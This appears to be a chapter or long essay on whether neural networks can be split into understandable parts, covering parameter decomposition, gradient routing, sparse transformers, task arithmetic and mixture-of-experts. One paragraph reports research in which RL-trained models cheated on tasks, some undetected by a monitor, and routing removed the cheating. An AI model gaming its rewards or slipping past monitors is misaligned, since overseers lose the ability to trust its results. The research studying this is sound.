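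The model did much worse when the search for harmful removals ran for more steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every token the same probability. After 20 steps it was 0.83, so the damaged model gave the tokens the original expected about 2.3 times less probability on average. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Every removal affected only pieces that the method had marked as partly or wholly unneeded. Some of the divergence may come from the harmless interference already described, but Bushnaq and colleagues think that a better decomposition could withstand much more.

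They also compared the pieces with transcoders for the MLP layers. With each method's usual training, the pieces reproduced the model better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. The comparison gave the pieces an advantage, because they were trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

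When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than the pieces in the setting they were trained for. For instance, when each layer received the original model's activations, one transcoder raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the pieces. But when each layer received activations altered by earlier replacements, transcoders with the same training raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. The transcoders seem to have learned to do well in one setting rather than to reproduce what each layer computes.

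Feature splitting was also much rarer among the pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a small transcoder with one eight times larger, 57% of the smaller transcoder's units had more than one match in the larger one. In a similar comparison between two decompositions, 2.7% of the pieces did.

To test whether the pieces had recognisable meanings, they gave a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with the pieces as with transcoders trained in the usual way. This gives some support to semantic decomposability, but the test shows only that the texts that activate a piece have something in common, not what the piece does with them.

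### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study a transformer's attention one head at a time, but a piece of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces remained in use. Because attention depends on the product of the query and key matrices, each head's attention score is a sum of contributions from the 720 query-key pairs.

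One pair of pieces makes the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. The model needs both pieces for almost every token. Their weights are largest in the head that attends most strongly to the previous token, but are also substantial in other heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. A researcher who studied the heads separately would have found several that partly did the same job, and might have missed that one pair of pieces was responsible.

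Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but the model usually needs it only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". The piece affects attention by matching two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". The query piece is not independent, but its role is clear because describing it requires mentioning only these two key pieces. The mechanism is crude, since the verb sometimes matches an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

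### Six pieces or 150

Tracing a whole prediction takes many more pieces. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of six pieces that predicts "her" by itself. When they also required the prediction to hold while other pieces were removed, both at random and in deliberately harmful ways, they found 150.

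| Set of pieces | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability after harmful removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The full model uses these pathways, and removing one of the pieces from it changes its top prediction to "his". But the six pieces alone predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because they leave out pathways that make other words more likely. The harmful removals confirm that the prediction depends on much more than these six pieces.

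The set of 150 pieces is more complete, though still not fully resistant to harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it. For the same sentence about a prince, they found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150. Much of the explanation of one sentence may therefore apply to a similar one.

The pieces can also depend strongly on one another. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.693, more than the original probability, while the joint drop is 0.501. On a logarithmic scale, the separate drops add up to 2.05, less than the joint drop of 2.48, so the interaction has the opposite sign. Both pieces have a recognisable function in predicting closing brackets, but neither makes a fixed contribution on either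 scale.

### Editing one piece by hand

If researchers know what a piece does, they should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

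They compared this with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The manual edit needed no further training, and its success is good evidence that they had understood the piece. But they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours would be as easy to edit.

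### What the method takes for granted

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise, they argue, people couldn't divide it into separate functional units. Their experiment could have counted against this assumption, even though training rewards the method for using few pieces. If the model had no separate parts, using only 2% of the pieces should have ruined its predictions. It made them moderately worse, which partly supports the assumption.

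The assumption is more of a problem for mechanisms that the network uses all the time, so a network's most general abilities might be the hardest to divide. In an online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant guessed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The identity matrix with inputs in all directions is a small example. If every input needs both pieces of a split, the number of pieces per input gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

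The decomposition also leaves some of the model unexplained. The leftover weights are small, but removing them loses the equivalent of 18% of the model's training. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the matrix that converts tokens into activations and back, which contains about 39 million of the 67 million parameters. Even for the other matrices, they mostly traced how strongly one piece influenced another on a given input. That isn't enough to calculate the model's output, because it reduces each nonlinear interaction to a single number.

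The method also leaves a gap because the network that predicts which pieces an input needs doesn't explain why the input needs them. Researchers have to work that out separately. Like the model it helps to explain, this network is a transformer, but its internal vectors have 2,048 entries rather than 768. The random and harmful removals still make it difficult for the network to do the model's work itself.

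The most obvious limitation is the model's size: Llama-7B has about a hundred times as many parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues also examined only a few of the model's behaviours. Overlapping teams developed all three methods and ran most of the tests, so the results need more independent checks.

### One decomposition or many

Talk of finding a network's components suggests that there is one correct set. Bushnaq and colleagues call good components candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they concede in a footnote that the existence of such mechanisms outside toy models is a philosophical assumption.

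One way to test this is to run the method again with different random choices. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages were 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for the directions they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole pieces the average was only 0.28, because two pieces are similar only if their read directions and write directions are both similar. Transcoders with their usual training were much more consistent, averaging 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Training them on the final output as well lowered these averages to 0.44 and 0.35.

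Low consistency could mean that the method often fails to find the right components. It could also mean that many sets of components are equally good, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider quite possible. The small network that had learned XOR, for example, contained several circuits that each worked. If the same is true here, a component has a meaning only as part of a particular decomposition, and two researchers could give different correct accounts of the same weights. They could still compare their accounts by each using their own components to make the same change to the model's behaviour, then checking whether the edited models also agree on other text.

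## Training networks so that their parts stay separate

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network after training. Developers can also choose the parts beforehand and change the training procedure to keep them separate. The procedure can restrict which weights each example updates, restrict the connections between units, or train parts on separate data and combine them later. These methods test the argument from joint training, because if joint training makes parameters hard to understand one at a time, training them less jointly should reduce that difficulty.

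### Choosing which weights an example can change

Backpropagation normally lets a training example change every weight that affected its prediction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these changes. The network makes its prediction as usual, but during the backward pass the method multiplies the gradient at chosen activations by a mask whose values, usually 0 or 1, depend on the example.

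Suppose the developers of the quiz network want everything it learns from tutored pupils to end up in unit B, so that they can delete it later. Mira had tutoring, so for her example they set the mask to 0 at unit A and 1 at unit B. No gradient then reaches w₁ or w₂. But w₅ multiplies A's activation after the mask, so it still gets its usual gradient of 5, and some of what the network learns from Mira's example ends up outside B.

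Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap by masking the gradients of the parameters themselves. Their method, selective gradient masking, updates a weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × m × g.

Here η is the learning rate and g is the example's gradient for w. The mask m is 0 if the example belongs to the target subject and w lies outside the part assigned to that subject. Otherwise it is 1. Mira's gradients under the three procedures are:

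| Parameter | Unit | Ordinary training | Gradient routing | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ | A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| w₃ | B | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| w₄ | B | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| w₅ | A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| w₆ | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before any update, deleting B changes Mira's prediction to 5. After one update with selective gradient masking, deleting B still gives exactly 5, so the update has not changed the rest of the network. After one update with gradient routing at a learning rate of 0.01, deleting B gives 4.875.

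Shilov and colleagues also train the rest of the network to work without the assigned part, by setting that part to zero when they train on text they know is about other subjects. They train the whole network as usual on text without a reliable label.

The two parts still depend on each other to some extent. Mira's error includes A's contribution, so B learns to correct whatever A predicts. A also depends on B, because the whole network is active on unlabelled text and the errors that update A depend partly on B. A record of updates would therefore show no effect of the target examples on weights outside their part, even though training without those examples could have given those weights different values.

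### Removing the assigned part

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 units in each of the first eight MLP layers. Removing those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text. At that point the units were not separate from the rest of the network, since the model relied on them for general text too.

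Cloud and colleagues then repaired the damaged model by training it on general text for 32 steps, and trained it on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text. The difference was nearly as large when they ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

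In a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues assigned biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each block of layers. They then removed biology from the model, which needed no repair afterwards. The resulting model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. On culture, geography and history, the drop in performance was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

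The penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%. Some penalty is unavoidable because biology helps to predict articles on these subjects. Leaving the biology articles out of the training data led to a 7% penalty, and leaving out the related articles as well led to a 67% penalty. Selective gradient masking therefore removed some knowledge that filtering out only the biology articles would have kept, though it also removed more biology than either filter did.

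Knowledge can also be suppressed in a model rather than removed, in which case a little further training brings it back. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture that included biology. It needed 92 million biology tokens to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model, while a model whose knowledge of biology had been suppressed after ordinary training needed only 13 million. The stricter of the two filtered models also needed 92 million, which suggests that removing the assigned part was about as thorough as never training on the subject.

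The method doesn't need a label on every example. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they removed the part of the network assigned to Spanish, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They argue that once the assigned part handles Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part too, and gradients measured in a fully labelled run support this. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. Joint training can therefore help keep parts separate once a separation exists.

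These experiments produce parts that people can remove. A part is named "biology" because biology data updated it, so the name doesn't describe what any weight inside it computes. Cloud and colleagues came closer to a part with a recognisable meaning when they routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single entry of a model's residual stream. Adding a number to this entry made the model write about California. The entry's meaning was broader than its label, though, since the tokens it promoted most strongly included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

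Later work has applied the idea to larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small removable modules to each MLP layer, one for each category of specialised data, alongside a large core that is always active. Each example's labels determine which modules are active and which of those it updates. According to Anthropic's post of the same name, one model trained this way can approximate several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data filtered out. The tests covered models with 50 million to five billion parameters. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its products.

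Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to behaviour instead of knowledge. They added two sets of neurons to already trained models, then rewarded the models for solving tasks they could also cheat on. When a monitor detected cheating, only one set received the update. Removing that set afterwards eliminated most or all of the cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect. The models often did worse at the intended task than models trained in other ways, possibly because some useful learning had gone into the removed set.

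### A separate subnetwork for each input

Routing changes which data a weight learns from. Developers can instead keep the same data and shared loss but change how the weights connect.

An additive model gives each input a subnetwork of its own and adds up the results:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Setting w₂ and w₃ to zero would turn the quiz network into a model of this kind, because A would then depend only on revision and B only on tutoring. In a larger version, each subnetwork could have many layers, but nobody would need to interpret their weights. Because f₁ takes one number and returns one number, people could plot it as a curve and read off how many marks each hour of revision adds.

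Training still fits all the subnetworks together, so the curve for revision can change if the developers leave out tutoring and train again, just as the coefficients in the flu regression can. The curves are also slightly ambiguous, because adding 1 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 1 from every value of f₂ leaves the model's output unchanged. Requiring each curve to average zero over the training data removes this ambiguity. After training, changing one subnetwork doesn't affect the contributions of the others, so the model has full functional decomposability at the level of subnetworks. If the inputs have clear names, it comes close to semantic decomposability too. But each curve depends on all the training examples, so the parts are no easier to trace to data than regression coefficients are.

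The price is that an additive model can't represent interactions between inputs. Suppose pupils get a bonus mark only if they both revised and had tutoring, and that equal numbers of pupils did both, one or neither of each kind:

| Revised | Tutored | Actual bonus | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 |

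The best additive model is wrong by a quarter of a mark for everybody, however large its subnetworks are. Developers can add a subnetwork for the pair and still plot its output as a surface, but interactions among three or four inputs soon become impossible to draw. Additive models suit language particularly badly, because the effect of "good" on the meaning of a review depends on whether "not" comes before it, and a model that gave every word a separate contribution would miss this.

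### Transformers with very few connections

A less drastic restriction lets any input affect any output but allows few connections in between. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, starting with all the weights and keeping fewer as training proceeded. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and each neuron has only a few connections.

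Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At the same accuracy, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model did not contain an intact backup circuit.

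The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. (A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.) Gao and colleagues describe how it works without leaving anything out:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
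- That signal decides which closing mark the model predicts.

This is close to how someone might have programmed it. Each part's meaning fits in one sentence, and the connections show how the parts work together.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second bracket. The full model did start to make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, which were trained without the restriction. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

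Like dense models, these models learned from mixed batches by reducing one shared loss, and every example could update every weight they kept. Their circuits were still much easier to understand, so much of the difficulty with ordinary networks seems to come from how densely their weights are connected rather than from mixing the data.

However, the separation is incomplete because some nodes in the circuits also have other functions, especially in the more complex tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, so a full description of those channels would be much longer than a description of how they count brackets.

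Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but argues that the circuits don't reflect how the models compute their answers. The search finds a small set of nodes that can do the task while the others are frozen, and the full network may use those nodes differently. Gao and colleagues agree that fixing nodes at their average activation is an imperfect test. The bracket prediction is harder to dismiss on these grounds because they checked it on the full model, but it concerns only one circuit.

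Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this is still a challenge.

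Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

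### Rules for single weights

Sparse models make it possible to ask again whether single weights can be understood on their own. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those places. One rule picks out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

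To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. The share of the damage that a partial restoration repairs is

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.002, that recovers 80% of the increase. If keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.009, that recovers 10%. A weight passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would count as an explanation.

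Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably. They tested a sample of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four models:

| Model | Type | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's model of simple stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's model of simple stories | dense | 1.5% |
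| Pythia-70M | dense | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but more than 90% of the weights tested in the sparse model still had none. Some of them may have a meaning that the rules couldn't express. Nearly all the rules concerned a token and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that mattered whenever a sentence was about a person would have failed. The percentages depend a good deal on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

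In the code model, one neuron responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Some of these weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Their individual roles can be described in a few words, even though they were trained jointly with all the other weights. But a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does, so it gives only part of the meaning that semantic decomposability requires.

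### Adding up separately trained changes

Another way to avoid joint training is to train parts separately and hope that they work together. In task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, developers fine-tune a separate copy of a trained model for each task. Subtracting the original weights θ₀ from a copy's weights gives a task vector, τ. They can add several task vectors to the original weights to get a model that does several tasks, or subtract one to weaken an ability.

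The copies have to start from the same weights. Networks trained from different random starts may have their hidden units in different orders, and adding their weights together would then mix unrelated units.

For two task vectors to combine without interference, each must leave the other's task alone. For every input x from the first task, this requires

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁),

and the same with the tasks exchanged. Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard, who studied this condition in 2023, call it weight disentanglement.

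The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other. For example, a task vector that changes only w₄ and w₆ in the quiz network has no effect on Tom's prediction, because he had no tutoring and unit B is inactive for him. A second task vector, made from one update on Tom's example with a learning rate of 0.01, raises w₁ to 1.04 and w₅ to 2.02. Mira's prediction depends on both weights, so adding this vector to the original weights raises her prediction from 4 to 4.21.

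Hidden layers are not the only source of interference. The two-weight model is linear, but adding the weights it learned from two overlapping examples gave wrong predictions for both. In a linear model, the second task vector has to be orthogonal to the first task's inputs. For small changes to a deep network, the corresponding requirement is

∇f(x) · τ₂ = 0,

where ∇f(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. For larger changes even this is not enough, since the gradient itself changes along the way. Task arithmetic often works reasonably well in practice, so fine-tuned models must satisfy the condition approximately, but developers have to check each combination.

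A task vector is easy to trace to data because one dataset produced it. Subtracting it restores the original weights exactly if nobody has trained the combined model further. But it represents only what fine-tuning on that dataset changed, and it can change every weight in the network.

### Experts trained on separate data

Adding task vectors puts all the changes into the same weights. *FlexOlmo* (2025) avoids this by giving each dataset its own weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses the subnetworks, or experts, for each token. Organisations with private data can each train an expert without sharing the data. The developers then combine these experts with one trained on public data, using a router that needs no joint training. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert, and with it the data it was trained on, without retraining.

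Tests used public text and seven specialised datasets that stood in for private ones. Combining the public expert with the others brought an average relative improvement of 41%. The combined model did 10.1% better on average than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. It also beat an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained with unrestricted access to all the data and the same amount of compute, so keeping the data apart did not make the model worse in these tests.

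Of these methods, this one gives the clearest answer to the question about data, because whole experts are trained on known datasets. But the weights within each expert are still trained jointly, so individual weights are no easier to trace or explain. Training an expert on one kind of data also doesn't guarantee that it is useful only for that kind. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of some handwritten digits, and found that other digits, which it had not been trained on, could also be reconstructed from its codes with little error. They needed gradient routing and a penalty on large activations to confine each group of digits to its own half of the code.

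Most mixture-of-experts models train all their experts together and let the router decide who gets what. Left alone, the router may send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers add a load-balancing loss, typically

N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N).

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is lowest when every expert gets an equal share. Whether this discourages specialisation depends on which tokens the developers count when they compute the shares.

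Suppose there are two experts, and the router confidently sends all code to the first and all stories to the second. If the loss covers a group that contains only code, the shares are 1 and 0, and the loss is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the highest value it can have here. The router can lower it only by sending some code to the story expert. If the loss covers equal amounts of code and stories, the shares are a half each, and the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the lowest possible. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and developers commonly calculated this loss separately for each small group. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported that counting tokens over the whole batch instead let experts specialise more by subject and improved the model's performance.

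Equal shares of tokens allow experts to specialise but do not ensure it, since random routing would also produce equal shares. *Routing in Gradient Space: Balanced Usage Is Not Expert Specialization* (2026) adds a training signal for the router that favours sending examples with similar gradient directions to the same expert. These examples would change the expert's weights in similar ways, so grouping them should reduce the interference between them.

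The Allen Institute for AI trained all the experts in *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, together and without assigning subjects to them in advance. For a given task, the model performs nearly as well with 12.5% of its experts as with all of them. Joint training can therefore produce groups of experts that work without the others, although people still have to find out what each group does.

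## Explaining a network with and without separable parts

There are at least three ways to explain a trained network. A mechanistic explanation describes the network's parts and how they work together. A whole-model explanation describes how the network's predictions depend on its inputs, and a set-up explanation describes how its developers trained it. Only a mechanistic explanation needs parts that people can tell apart, and those parts can still depend on one another.

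### Parts that work together

Philosophers of science have long studied how biologists explain things by finding mechanisms. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies their account of mechanisms to neural networks. On this account, a mechanism consists of entities, their activities and their organisation, which together produce a phenomenon. In a steam engine's governor, for example, the arms and the valve are entities, swinging and closing are activities, and the linkage between the arms and the valve is part of the organisation.

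Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks much as biologists study organisms. Researchers would use decomposition and localisation, as Bechtel and Richardson described them, and recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from what they learned about its parts.

Their main example is a study by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible and used them to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. Some neurons seemed to detect curves, so the team traced their connections back to the input. They found that the earliest neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

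To rule out that the neurons were responding only to a few familiar curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. Finally, the team set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and this network responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe how it works.

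Kästner and Crook consider the hand-built network a severe test, one that a wrong explanation would probably have failed. It is good evidence that the team understood the circuit. But the circuit contains only about 1% of the parameters of the 22-layer InceptionV1, and curves are easier to recognise and name than much of what a network might detect.

### How separable the parts have to be

The curve detectors can do nothing without the neurons that feed them, so a mechanistic explanation can use parts that depend on each other, as long as people can describe each part's job by mentioning only a few others. This is close to what Simon called near decomposability. Kästner and Crook also treat decomposability as a matter of degree, and think the only way to find out how far a particular network can be decomposed is to try.

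Researchers don't have to choose the right parts at the start, either. Rabiza describes decomposition as a process that begins with hypothetical parts and refines them as researchers learn more about the system. One of his examples is a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2023. The neurons were hard to interpret, so the team used a sparse autoencoder to divide the layer's activations into more than 4,000 features. In a blind comparison, one person rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The 2026 decomposition of a small language model revised the parts again, by dividing the weights instead of the activations.

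A researcher who can always revise the proposed parts never has to admit that a network has no separable parts. Each new division therefore has to pass tests that it could fail, such as recomposition or predicting what the network will do with new inputs.

Some networks may fail every such test. Rabiza concedes that complex networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. For these he suggests topological explanation, which uses the overall pattern of connections instead of the jobs of individual parts. For example, a rumour can spread quickly through a town because only a few acquaintances separate any two residents. This explanation doesn't require knowing what any particular resident did, but it can't help identify who started the rumour.

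Kästner and Crook are more optimistic. They point out that, unlike researchers who study brains, those who study networks know every connection weight, can run any experiment they like, and can design networks that are easier to investigate.

### When each parameter stands for something

Freiesleben and colleagues, who want scientists to learn about the world from models, call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the phenomenon. For example, the symbols in Newton's law of gravitation stand for the masses of two bodies, the distance between them, the force and the strength of gravity.

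Laura's line for maths marks is also elementwise representational, so she can draw conclusions about pupils directly from its parameters. The slope is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If her assumptions hold, including that the relationship is a straight line, pupils with one more point in Portuguese probably average between 0.63 and 0.91 more points in maths.

A model is holistically representational if it represents the phenomenon only as a whole. Freiesleben and colleagues put Laura's neural network in this category, and Duede reaches a similar conclusion about deep networks. Freiesleben and colleagues also consider whether researchers could make networks elementwise representational by showing that units or groups of units stand for concepts. They expect this to fail, partly because units often respond to several concepts and changing them usually doesn't affect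 predictions as expected. Several units may also respond to the same concept. Standard training does nothing to prevent this, and dropout discourages a network from relying on any one unit.

They add that most of the apparent successes involve images, where people can easily recognise parts within parts. They mention an exception, a type of image generator in which changing certain units changes the corresponding things in the pictures.

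These reasons make elementwise representation unlikely in an ordinary network, but they don't rule it out. Later work has found single weights with describable roles, though only in a minority of cases, even in networks with very sparse connections. The definition requires every element to represent something, so even many such weights would not satisfy it. But they would show that analysing individual elements, which Freiesleben and colleagues call hopeless, is worthwhile. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves allow for intermediate cases, since they place models on a continuum. They also note that even physics uses elements that are hard to interpret, such as the wave function.

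Like regression coefficients, the parameters of more elaborate models can represent things even when training fits them jointly. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained two models to predict the position of Mars in the sky from Tycho Brahe's observations. One model fitted flexible curves to the observed angles. The other used Kepler's assumption that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, and fitted the properties of that ellipse.

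The Keplerian model estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far the orbit departs from a circle) as 0.096 and its period as 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687. Training adjusted the model's two estimates together, yet each stands for a property of the orbit. The flexible curves also captured real patterns, including the times when Mars appears to move backwards, but none of their parameters is the eccentricity. The Keplerian parameters got their meaning from the theory that Freeborn had built into the model. He acknowledges that this makes its success less impressive as a discovery.

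### What Laura can learn from the whole network

Laura can't learn about pupils by reading her network's weights. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that she start with a question about pupils and work out whether a perfect version of the network could answer it. Her question is what maths mark to expect from pupils with a given Portuguese mark.

The network's training minimises squared error. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would predict the average maths mark of all pupils with the same inputs. Call this perfect predictor m. Its inputs, X, include much more than the Portuguese mark, so Laura has to average over the rest:

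expected maths mark at Portuguese mark p = average of m(X) over pupils whose Portuguese mark is p.

Suppose the predictor gives a maths mark of 11 for 60% of the pupils with a Portuguese mark of 14, and 13 for the other 40%. The expected maths mark is then 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 13 = 11.8. Repeating this for every Portuguese mark gives a curve called a conditional partial dependence plot. It is "conditional" because each average includes only pupils with that Portuguese mark. An ordinary partial dependence plot would set every pupil's Portuguese mark to 14 and leave the other inputs unchanged, which can create unrealistic pupils who have a mark of 14 but otherwise resemble pupils with a mark of 5.

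Laura has only her trained network, not the perfect predictor, and few of her pupils got certain marks. So she makes six extra copies of her data, with the Portuguese marks moved up or down by one, two or three points. She believes a pupil's mark could easily have been a little different on another day or with another teacher. She then averages the network's predictions at each mark.

The resulting curve suggests that maths marks depend strongly on Portuguese marks only between about 8 and 17. The estimates are fairly precise within that range, but outside it the confidence intervals are so wide that the true averages could be far from the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network itself, since networks that predict about equally well can produce different curves. The intervals also assume that training would find the perfect predictor on average, which nobody can test. The intervals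 may be too narrow because Laura has to reuse the same data to estimate how much the curve varies.

The curve doesn't force the relationship to be a straight line, which is an advantage over Laura's first model. But the drop in test error from 16.0 to 8.9 doesn't measure that advantage, because the network also had many inputs that the first model lacked. Laura could have answered her question without a network, by averaging the real maths marks of the pupils who got each Portuguese mark. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using machine learning for inference mainly when the outcome is harder to collect than the inputs, so that a model can fill gaps in the data. They advise against it when researchers can calculate the answer more reliably another way.

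The curve describes an association, so it can't tell Laura whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's maths. It also reveals nothing about how the network calculates its predictions. Two networks with the same predictions have the same curve, however different their weights. Kästner and Crook mention partial dependence plots for this reason, as "a far cry" from an explanation of how a model works as a whole. (They call that kind of explanation "holistic", which is nearly the opposite of how Freiesleben and colleagues use the word.)

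*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reviews evidence that many methods for explaining a finished model can also be unstable, and that some widely used ones can do no better than guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. The paper still defends using such methods in science, provided that researchers treat the results as approximations and test them against the phenomenon they are studying. This is a reasonable defence of Laura's curve, since she can check it against new pupils, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what the network itself is doing.

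### Explaining how the network was made

Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define and train an image classifier with millions of weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) concludes that, for now, people best understand networks through their architecture, objective, learning rule and the source of their data.

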